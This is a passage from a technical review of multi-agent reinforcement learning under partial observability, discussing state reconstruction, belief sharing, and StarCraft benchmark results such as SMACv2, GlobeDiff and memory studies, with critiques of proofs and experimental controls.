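Composite diffusion can also be slow, because the estimate has to pass through the agents one after another before they can act on it. Each message contains as many numbers as the state, whereas the four sensors could broadcast their observations in two bits each. Passing estimates makes more sense when observations are much larger than the state, as with camera images.

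Leaving out some agents shortens the chain, but the result then has to be consistent only with the histories of the agents that take part. With 25 sensors, some subsets converged to the wrong state. In the smaller example, sensor 3 alone would settle on Area 4 half the time, and nothing in a single result would show that it was wrong. Repeating the process from different starting points would reveal the uncertainty, because the results would differ.

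### Accuracy in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues also tested composite diffusion on SMACv2, a benchmark of StarCraft battles with varied starting positions and unit types. They collected states and observations from agents trained with MAPPO and measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

Here "peak" is the largest possible value of the signal. An increase of 3 dB halves the squared error. The main results are:

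| Data | One agent's history | Composite diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 28.20 dB | 30.77 dB |
| Test | 17.42 dB | 20.40 dB |

On test data, composite diffusion roughly halves the squared error, reducing the typical error from about 13% of the peak value to just under 10%. But poor generalization raises the error much more than pooling lowers it. A single agent's squared error is about 12 times as large on test data as on training data, so even the pooled estimates on test data are far less accurate than one agent's estimates on training data.

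Other test results support this:

| Setting | One agent's history | Composite diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 100,000 training samples, 5 observations, sight range 9 | 17.42 dB | 20.40 dB |
| 500,000 training samples | 23.22 dB | 25.49 dB |
| History of 1 observation | 20.77 dB | 23.54 dB |
| History of 10 observations | 16.54 dB | 18.94 dB |
| Sight range 5 | 15.94 dB | 17.90 dB |

Using five times as much training data improves a single agent's estimate by 5.8 dB, about twice the gain from pooling. Longer histories make the estimates worse, even though they contain everything that shorter ones do. They improve the estimates on training data, which suggests that the network overfits. An agent that uses only its current observation is slightly more accurate than a team whose agents use five observations each.

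Some of the gain from composite diffusion may not come from the other agents' observations. Wang and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that it reduces the average error even when each agent has only one fixed point and there is no uncertainty to resolve. In that case, the benefit comes from averaging out the network's errors. Averaging two estimates with independent errors of equal size would also halve the squared error.

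One could separate these effects by averaging several networks that all use the same agent's history. Another useful comparison would be a network that takes all the agents' observations at once, as one version of *GlobeDiff* (2026) does. The accuracy tests include neither comparison. They also count errors in every feature of the state, even those that don't affect decisions, so the win rates in the next section test usefulness more directly.

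### Exchanging beliefs with neighbours

Agents that exchange beliefs can combine evidence that makes a state more likely without ruling out the others. In the method of Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, each agent knows the probability P(oᵢ | s) of its own observations in every state. At each step, it updates its belief bᵢ and combines the result with its neighbours':

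ψᵢ(s) ∝ P(oᵢ | s) · bᵢ(s)^(1−δ)

bᵢ(s) ∝ Πⱼ ψⱼ(s)^cᵢⱼ

The first line is Bayes' rule, except that the exponent 1 − δ makes the agent gradually forget old evidence. The second is a geometric average, with weights cᵢⱼ like those the networked agents used to average their critics. This rule comes from *Adaptive Social Learning* (2020). In social learning, the members of a network form beliefs from their own observations and their neighbours' beliefs.

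The agents communicate at every step to make up for missing observations. Their rewards are private too, so they also average the parameters of their critics.

Averaging beliefs makes agents less confident than they should be. Suppose two agents in the tiger problem both hear the tiger on the left, and each believes with probability 0.85 that it is there. The average of their beliefs is still 0.85, but the correct belief given both readings is 0.97. *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing* (Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed, 2023) avoids this by raising each agent's P(oᵢ | s) to a power. If the power equals the number of agents, and all agents are linked with equal weights, every agent's belief matches the one a central processor would compute.

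In Zhaikhan and colleagues' method, each agent ignores how confident it is and acts as if the state it considers most probable were certainly correct, which simplifies the proofs. In the two-step tiger problem, agents that acted this way would lose the 3.3 points they gain from knowing when to wait.

### When beliefs identify the state

Zhaikhan and colleagues assume that for any two states, at least one agent's observations have different probabilities in the two states. In symbols, for every pair s and s′ there must be an agent i for which

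E[ log( P(oᵢ | s′) / P(oᵢ | s) ) ] > 0

where the average is over observations in state s′. Collective observability requires the agents to identify the state from one joint observation, while this condition lets them accumulate evidence over time. The tiger problem satisfies it while both agents listen, because the tiger's location changes what they are likely to hear. The sensors that miss half the targets in Areas 1 and 2 satisfy it too. Sensor 1 sometimes sees a target in Area 1 but never sees one in Area 2, so enough readings will distinguish the two if the target stays put. (The theory also excludes observations that are possible in one state and impossible in another, so the sensors would need a small rate of false alarms.)

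A second assumption is that the agents' observations are independent once the state is known. The example with bits u and v violates both assumptions. If v is the state, each agent's observation is a fair coin flip whatever the value of v. Both agents assign probability 1/2 to each value of v, and exchanging these beliefs doesn't change them.

*Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (2025) extends the approach to agents that don't know the probabilities of their observations in advance. It shows that agents can identify the state without modelling how their observations depend on one another. But such agents can't use information that exists only in that dependence.

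### How fast the state can change

Accumulating evidence takes time, and old evidence becomes misleading when the state changes. Suppose the tiger stays in one place for 100 steps and then moves, while the agents keep listening. If they never forget (δ = 0), they need about 100 more steps before the new evidence outweighs the old. With forgetting, the delay is about

log 2 / −log(1 − δ)

steps, or about 7 for δ = 0.1 and 1 for δ = 0.5. But agents that forget quickly rely on fewer readings, so they make more mistakes while the state is constant. *Adaptive Social Learning* finds that their error rate settles above zero, while the error rate of agents that never forget vanishes if the state never changes.

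The best compromise depends on how often the state changes. Let ε be the drift parameter, which is proportional to the probability of a change at each step. Khammassi, Bordignon and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Social Learning Scaling Law for Tracking Hidden Markov Models*, show how to choose δ so that, for small ε, the long-run probability that an agent's best guess is wrong is at most about

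κ · ε · log(1/ε)

The constant κ depends partly on how easily the agents can tell the states apart. The bound has this form because the agents need on the order of log(1/ε) steps to catch up after each change. When ε rises from 0.005 to 0.05, the bound becomes nearly six times as large. An optimal central processor that receives every observation has an error rate of the same form, with a different constant.

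In the simulation, ten agents tracked a state with two possible values. Four received observations with no information about the state, so they depended entirely on the others. The error rate fell with ε as predicted.

Zhaikhan and colleagues use this result to bound how much the critics and policies can differ from those of agents that see the state. They state that the gap can be made arbitrarily small if the state changes slowly enough, but their proof shows only that it is finite. As ε falls, the agents make fewer errors, but the proof also assumes larger total learning rates for the critics. The two effects cancel, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero.

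Information also crosses only one link of the network per step, so distant agents receive it late. Zhaikhan and Sayed earlier repeated the exchange several times within each step, which suits states that change quickly but requires more communication. Kayaalp and colleagues instead have agents predict how the state will change before they add new evidence. In their simulation, eight sensors tracked a target that moved around a 10×10 grid to evade them. The sensors' value estimates had errors comparable to those of sensors trained centrally. However, the sensors followed a fixed policy and needed a model of the target's movements.

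### Pistons that track a ball

Zhaikhan and colleagues tested their method on a row of pistons that move up and down to push a ball to the left. The state is the index of the piston below the ball. Each piston observes "seen" if the ball is above it or one of its immediate neighbours, and "unseen" otherwise.

They compared the method with the same learning algorithm given the true state, for change probabilities of 0.25 and 0.125. They plotted the estimates of only one piston, which were right most of the time and typically wrong just after the ball had moved. The method's total rewards were close to those obtained with the true state, especially when the ball moved less often.

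The experiment didn't include pistons that learn without communicating, so it doesn't show how much exchanging beliefs contributes. The theory also provides little information about these conditions, because its bound applies when ε is close to zero. Halving ε from 0.25 to 0.125 reduces ε · log(1/ε) by only a quarter.

Sharing raw observations would work better in this task. The pistons' observations together determine the ball's position, so one bit from each piston would be enough to locate it immediately. The belief update also discards useful information because it treats "unseen" as equally likely wherever the ball is. For example, pistons 1 and 2 both see the ball whether it is above piston 1 or piston 2. Piston 3 sees it only in the second case, so an "unseen" from piston 3 shows that the ball is above piston 1. The update ignores that observation, so the agents can't use their current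 observations to tell the two positions apart.

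## Reconstructing the state in StarCraft battles

In the sensor and piston tasks, the state was little more than the position of one or two objects. Researchers often test multi-agent methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the state is more complicated. Win rates in these battles show whether a reconstructed state helps agents act, but they are hard to interpret because agents can win many of the battles while observing almost nothing.

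### The benchmark and its standard algorithm

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark known as SMAC. Each of its 14 maps sets up a battle between two armies. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The agents win if they kill every enemy unit before time runs out. During training they also earn rewards for damage and kills.

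An agent sees the relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a distance of 9, and the last actions of the allies among them. It can't tell a teammate beyond that distance from a dead one. It can shoot at enemies within a distance of 6, and it also observes which attacks are currently possible. The full state is available only during training.

The usual algorithm is MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. If A is an action's advantage and r is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

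min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to more than 0.6 brings no further gain. MAPPO combines this rule with a centralized critic of the kind described earlier.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO on 23 maps, including some from an earlier version of SMAC. With the best critic input, MAPPO's median win rate was at least 96.9% on 18 maps and at least 84% on the other five. IPPO, whose critics take only local observations as input, was within four percentage points of MAPPO on every map except one with 27 agents, where IPPO won 69.5% of games and MAPPO won 93.8%.

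### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether these win rates show that the agents cope well with partial observability. They trained "open-loop" policies, which receive only the time step and the agent's number. Such a policy can do little more than replay a fixed sequence of actions, but that is enough to play optimally if every battle starts the same way and the game has no randomness. Each SMAC map always uses the same units in the same starting positions.

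Open-loop MAPPO won as often as ordinary MAPPO on four maps. On several others, its win rate was lower but still high. The open-loop version of QMIX, another popular algorithm, learned some maps that open-loop MAPPO could not. Neither learned a good policy on the remaining four maps (3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m).

According to the appendix, the open-loop agents still had the list of possible attacks, which shows which enemies are within shooting range. An agent could therefore learn to attack a particular enemy as soon as it appeared on the list. The results show that agents need very little information on many maps, but not that they need none.

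Ellis and colleagues taught networks to predict the value estimates of trained QMIX agents, first from all features of the battle and then from only the time step. Hiding everything but the time step raised the typical error by at most 7% of the average value on any SMAC map they tested.

The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random in every episode and gives each unit type its own sight and shooting ranges instead of uniform ones. Open-loop policies failed on every SMACv2 map, and hiding the features now raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically.

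Randomness forces agents to use their own observations, but they may not need each other's. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's decision, and the other agent doesn't know it and can't infer it. Information that no agent can discover doesn't make partial observability meaningful under this definition.

One variant creates this kind of partial observability by restricting which agents can see each enemy. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other agent gets one random draw, with probability p of success, that determines whether it can ever see that enemy. The variant also removes the list of possible attacks, because agents could use it to detect enemies they were not supposed to see. With six agents against five enemies, MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving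 some maps at p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Results for p = 0.5 were similar to those for p = 0.

The agents have no message channel, so they can share what they see only through their movements and attacks. Even with a perfect channel, they could not always recover the missing state. At p = 0, if the agent that first spotted an enemy dies, no surviving agent can see that enemy, so the team's joint observations no longer include it.

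### How GlobeDiff estimates the state

*GlobeDiff*, a paper from February 2026, gives each agent an estimate of the full state to act on. Like composite diffusion, its method starts from random noise and turns it into a plausible state over several steps. It uses one of two inputs, x:

- the agent's own recent observations, from the current step and the three before it;
- all agents' current observations.

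Only the second input pools anything, and it requires every agent to receive the others' observations before it acts.

Many states can fit the same input. GlobeDiff represents the choice among them with a latent variable z, a list of 16 numbers. During training, one network sees both x and the true state s, and produces a z that helps reconstruct s. A second network learns to predict the distribution of z from x alone, and at execution only this second network is available. The training objective is to minimize

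E[ ‖ε − ε̂(noisy s, x, z)‖² ] + β · KL( q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z | x) )

The first term is the error in predicting the noise ε added to the state during training. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes differences between the two networks' distributions of z.

When the four sensors that sometimes miss a target all report nothing, the target is equally likely to be in Area 1 or Area 2. During training, z can record which area the target was in. At execution, z adds no information about the target, so the second network can only pick an area at random. But z lets the model generate either possible state instead of a blend of both.

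### What the error bound means

The paper's main theorem bounds the expected squared error of a generated state ŝ:

E‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ 2W² + 4 Var(s | x)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of states the model generates for x and the true distribution of states given x. It is the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Better training reduces W. The variance Var(s | x), or σ², is the average squared distance between the true state and the mean μ of all states that fit x. It depends only on what the agents observed, so no model can reduce it. If x determines the state, σ² is zero and the bound becomes 2W².

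The printed proof contains a mistake. It applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, but the inequality holds only for the distances themselves. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the distance from 0 to 2 is 1 + 1, but its square is 4, which is more than 1² + 1². The correct version of this step is

E‖ŝ − μ‖² ≤ (W + σ)²

The theorem survives the correction. GlobeDiff generates ŝ from x and fresh noise, so ŝ and s are independent once x is known. Their squared distances from μ therefore add up:

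E‖ŝ − s‖² = E‖ŝ − μ‖² + σ² ≤ (W + σ)² + σ² ≤ 2W² + 3σ²

The last step uses the fact that 2Wσ is at most W² + σ². The result is slightly stronger than the printed bound.

Even a perfect model, with W = 0, has an expected squared error of 2σ². When all four sensors report nothing, the two possible states are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and σ² is 1/2. A generated state is correct half the time and has a squared error of 2 otherwise, which averages to 1. The blend (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) always has a squared error of 1/2, although it describes a situation that can't occur. Generating realistic states therefore makes the squared error worse, so any benefit has to come from better decisions.

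A second theorem covers inputs that fit several well-separated clusters of states. It guarantees that a generated state will be close to the centre of one cluster, but not necessarily the one that contains the true state.

### Acting on a generated state

To save computation, GlobeDiff trains its policy on true states and gives it generated ones only when the agents act. The policy then has no direct indication of how uncertain a generated state is. Each agent also starts from its own noise, so two agents with the same input can generate different states.

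The tiger problem shows what this could cost. Suppose both agents have listened once and pooled their readings. Each then uses a perfect model to generate a state, and acts as if that state were certainly correct by opening the door with the treasure:

- If the readings agree, each agent generates the correct state with probability 0.97, but they open different doors about 6% of the time.
- If the readings disagree, they open different doors half the time.

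This action earns about −5.0 on average. Agents that use the pooled readings optimally earn 12.8, and agents that listen again earn −2. If both agents used the same random numbers, they would always generate the same state and earn 9.5, which is also what they earn when both act on a single reading.

Errors probably matter less in StarCraft, since agents generate a new state at every step and one wrong shot rarely decides a battle. But the example shows that a model can be perfectly accurate in the theorem's sense and still lead to poor decisions.

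### Which information the experiments hide

Before testing GlobeDiff, the researchers checked whether standard StarCraft battles were suitable. When they reduced the agents' sight range from 9 to 3, MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03. They concluded that the remaining observations contained enough information. The list of possible attacks may have helped the agents too, because it can reveal enemies that are within shooting range but out of sight.

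They therefore removed the types and health of enemy units from every agent's observations, so the joint observations no longer determine the state, and pooling can't directly recover either feature. The agents can still infer some of the missing information. On the original maps, the enemy's unit types never change, so a policy can learn them during training. On SMACv2 maps with equal numbers, both armies contain the same mix of types, so an agent that knows all its allies' types, which pooling can help it learn, also knows which types it is fighting. Health is harder to infer because it depends on every attack since the start of the battle, while the current observations include only the allies' latest actions.

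The researchers compared GlobeDiff with three earlier methods. One learns beliefs from an agent's history, one predicts how other agents' policies will change, and one learns which agents should exchange messages. GlobeDiff did better than all three on most maps, with three training runs per method. The paper gives exact win rates only for a comparison with MAPPO and an enlarged MAPPO that has about as many parameters as GlobeDiff:

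| Map | GlobeDiff's input | MAPPO | Enlarged MAPPO | GlobeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | All agents' observations | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | All agents' observations | 21% | 24% | 38% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | All agents' observations | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | All agents' observations | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | All agents' observations | 6% | 7% | 12% |
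| Terran, 10 against 11 | All agents' observations | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| MMM2 | Own history | 27% | 1% | 49% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Own history | 20% | 1% | 28% |
| 6h_vs_8z | Own history | 12% | 1% | 47% |

The two largest gains were on 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, where agents did not pool observations at execution. GlobeDiff instead helped them make better use of their own histories.

MAPPO's results on the last three maps are far below the 84% to 91% that Yu and colleagues reported with all features visible. Hiding enemy health may explain much of the difference, but the training settings also differed. The *GlobeDiff* experiments reused each batch of data for 15 rounds of updates. Yu and colleagues found that 15 rounds led to poor policies, especially on MMM2 and corridor, and recommended at most 10 for difficult maps. Because GlobeDiff builds on MAPPO, this setting may have lowered both methods' results.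 GlobeDiff's advantage over a well-tuned MAPPO could be smaller or larger.

The enlarged MAPPO is a weak control on the same three maps. Its 1% win rate suggests that training failed, so it can't show whether extra capacity would have helped.

### Raw joint observations as the fair comparison

On the SMACv2 maps, GlobeDiff's agents receive their teammates' observations but ordinary MAPPO's agents do not, so GlobeDiff could win more often simply because its agents communicate. To isolate the effect of communication, the researchers also tested a version of MAPPO whose policy takes all the agents' raw observations as input.

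This is the fair comparison because both methods have the same information about the current battle. GlobeDiff computes its estimate from x and random noise, so the estimate can't contain anything about the battle that x does not. The best values that agents can reach with each input therefore satisfy

V*(generated state) ≤ V*(raw joint observations)

If GlobeDiff still wins more often, the reason must be that its input is easier to learn from.

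MAPPO with raw joint observations did worse than ordinary MAPPO on some maps. In principle it could have matched ordinary MAPPO on every map by ignoring the teammates' observations. The agents received the information on time but didn't learn to use it, and the longer input made learning harder.

Such an input is difficult for a policy to use. With ten agents, it is ten times as long as one agent's observation, and the same enemy can appear in it up to ten times, each time with a position relative to a different agent. A policy also learns only from rewards, which don't show how to combine these descriptions. GlobeDiff learns from true states, so every training example includes the state it should reconstruct from the joint observations.

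Yu and colleagues found something similar for critics. When they compared several inputs for MAPPO's critic, joining all the agents' observations into one list was ineffective, particularly on maps with many agents. The game's own summary of the state worked better, and combining it with the agent's own observation worked better still. The summary alone did less well on the hardest maps, probably because it leaves out details such as which attacks the agent can make.

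Training on true states was not enough by itself. The researchers replaced GlobeDiff's diffusion model with two simpler networks, a standard feed-forward network and a variational autoencoder, which also uses a latent variable. Neither did significantly better than ordinary MAPPO on most maps. The researchers attribute this to the networks' limited capacity. Another possible reason is that the policy trained only on true states, while a feed-forward network tends to output blends of possible states, which the policy has never seen. Training the policy on each network's own estimates would have tested this.

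The paper also gives no numerical error for the reconstructed states. It only shows two-dimensional maps in which the true and generated states look alike, so the win rates are the main evidence that the estimates are useful.

### Beliefs from an agent's own history

In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) also train a model on true states, but their agents don't communicate afterwards. Agents first act at random while a simulator records the state. Each agent then learns a variational autoencoder that predicts the state from that agent's own history. After that, every agent trains its policy separately, without access to the state.

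The policy receives the agent's current observation and a belief, which consists of the predicted state and a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. Unlike GlobeDiff's policy, it also trains on these estimates, so it can learn to act differently when the prediction is uncertain.

Pritz and Leung tested the method, Belief-I2Q, on four grid worlds, with three training runs each. They compared it with two recurrent Q-learning methods that learn only from rewards:

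| Task | What the agents don't know at first | Belief-I2Q's result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Which of three treasures is real, until one agent visits an oracle that reveals it for a single step | Higher reward, faster learning |
| Gathering | What lies outside the area that the agents currently see | Higher reward, slower learning |
| Escape Room | Where the keys and exit are in unexplored areas | Higher reward, faster learning |
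| HoneyComb | Which two of six fields are worth more, known to only 2 of 10 agents | Poor, as were the other methods |

In the Oracle task, the beliefs behave as intended. Before a visit to the oracle, the average predicted location is near the midpoint of the three treasures, with high uncertainty. Afterwards, it moves to the correct treasure.

The method succeeded in tasks where the agents had little information to exchange. In the Oracle task, all agents receive the same observation. In Gathering, according to the paper, the environment already combines the areas the agents see, and the explored map in Escape Room appears to be shared as well. Agents in these tasks need memory or good guesses about unseen areas, but they don't need another agent's view.

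HoneyComb is the only task in which some agents have information that others lack. The eight uninformed agents could learn which fields are better only by watching where the two informed agents go. However, the belief model was trained on random movements, in which informed agents don't head for the better fields, so it couldn't learn that their movements are informative. A single message from an informed agent would have solved the problem.

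Belief-I2Q had access to true states at some stage and the other two methods never did, so some of its advantage may come from this extra data rather than from how it represents uncertainty.

### Agents that agree instead of observing

SMACv2 was a response to battles that agents could win with fixed action sequences. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more general. Agents that train together can often settle on a convention, such as always taking the same action, and then don't need to observe or remember anything.

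They demonstrate this with the Prediction Game. Four agents sit in a ring, and each sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. At every step, each agent chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three. The agents share a reward that increases with the number of correct predictions. The game appears to require careful modelling of the other agents.

Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO agents with and without memory. They also trained "blind" versions, which receive no input at all, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow fixed patterns. The scores are averages over ten runs:

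| Agents | With the partners they trained with | With two new partners |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent without memory has the same action probabilities at every step, so it can score well only if the agents settle on nearly constant actions. Each agent then learns from its rewards what to predict. Agents that could observe their neighbours did only slightly better than blind ones, and they lost this advantage with new partners. Their actions also had little statistical connection with their observations.

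The same networks can learn to use their observations when the task requires it. In a second experiment, two of the partners followed fixed cycles throughout training. Each repeated one action for several steps before moving to the next, and started each episode at a random point in its cycle, so no convention could predict its actions. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The first result was therefore due to the task rather than a limitation of the learning method.

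Tessera and colleagues then looked for similar effects in three established benchmarks:

- In two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, agents without memory did almost as well as agents with it. The observations included the entire discard pile, which reduces the need to remember.
- In MABrax, where several agents each control part of a robot's body, agents without memory did better than agents with it. Even blind agents made some progress on several robots.
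- In SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, agents with memory did much better on a SMACv2-style map with five units per side.

They also measured how much information the agents' inputs carry about their actions, as a share of the maximum possible. In Hanabi the figure was 69% for the current observation and 32% for the network's memory. In SMAX the figures were 22% and 33%. The SMAX figure is much lower than Hanabi's for observations but almost equal for memory, although the paper describes the SMAX values as much lower. The memory figures also overstate the role of the past, because a recurrent network's memory includes the current observation.

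### Which benchmarks need hidden information

The 2026 study by Tessera and colleagues, which found that memory helped in only 16 of 37 scenarios, corrects for this overlap. It measures what an agent's history adds to its current observation:

I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ)

This is the conditional mutual information between history and action, the amount that hᵢ reveals about aᵢ once oᵢ is known. By the study's criterion, agents benefit from memory if those with memory earn significantly more reward than those without it over ten paired runs, and if this mutual information exceeds its average on data with shuffled actions.

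Three more measures concern pairs of agents. The first is private information flow, which detects whether an agent's history helps predict a teammate's action. The second detects whether the agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what their current observations explain. The third detects whether one agent's past helps predict what another does next. The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion:

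| Benchmark | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
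| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

The last three columns use a lenient test. A scenario passes if any agent, under any of up to four training methods, exceeds the average for shuffled data. Pure noise would exceed that average about half the time, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

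The Overcooked results still suggest that private information flow measures something real. In the original cooking game, where every agent sees everything, only 1 of 5 layouts passes. In the second version, which hides information from some agents, 9 of 11 pass.

Memory didn't help in any layout of the second version, which may be a failure of learning. Agents with memory can ignore it, so they should never do worse than agents without it. Yet in 14 of the 37 scenarios, the median difference was in favour of agents without memory. As with MAPPO and raw joint observations, extra information seems to have made learning harder.

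Memory helps on all nine of the original StarCraft maps, which looks inconsistent with the open-loop experiments. But a network with memory can count steps, so part of its advantage might come from replaying a learned sequence of actions. The gains could also be too small to affect who wins.

Private information flow appears in two-thirds of the original maps and two-thirds of the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues take this as a sign that the redesign may not have achieved its aim of making partial observability more meaningful. But Ellis and colleagues designed the variant with hidden enemies for that purpose, and Tessera's study didn't include it. Random teams and positions mainly prevent agents from memorizing a battle.

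The only benchmark in which every scenario passed all four tests is MPE, a set of simple tasks with moving particles. Its three tasks differ in how one agent's information can reach another:

- In Speaker-Listener, the task described earlier in which only the speaker sees the goal, each message consists of three numbers. Memory raised the median return by 14.8, more than in the other two tasks, and the speaker's past had a strong influence on what the listener did next.
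- In Simple Reference, each agent sees the other's goal and can describe it through a channel of ten numbers. Memory raised returns by 6.5, but the agents relied on their histories least, since the goal information was available at every step.
- In Simple Spread, agents have to cover different landmarks without any message channel. Memory raised returns by only 2.5, but private information flow was the highest of the three, apparently because each agent has to work out which landmarks the others are heading for.
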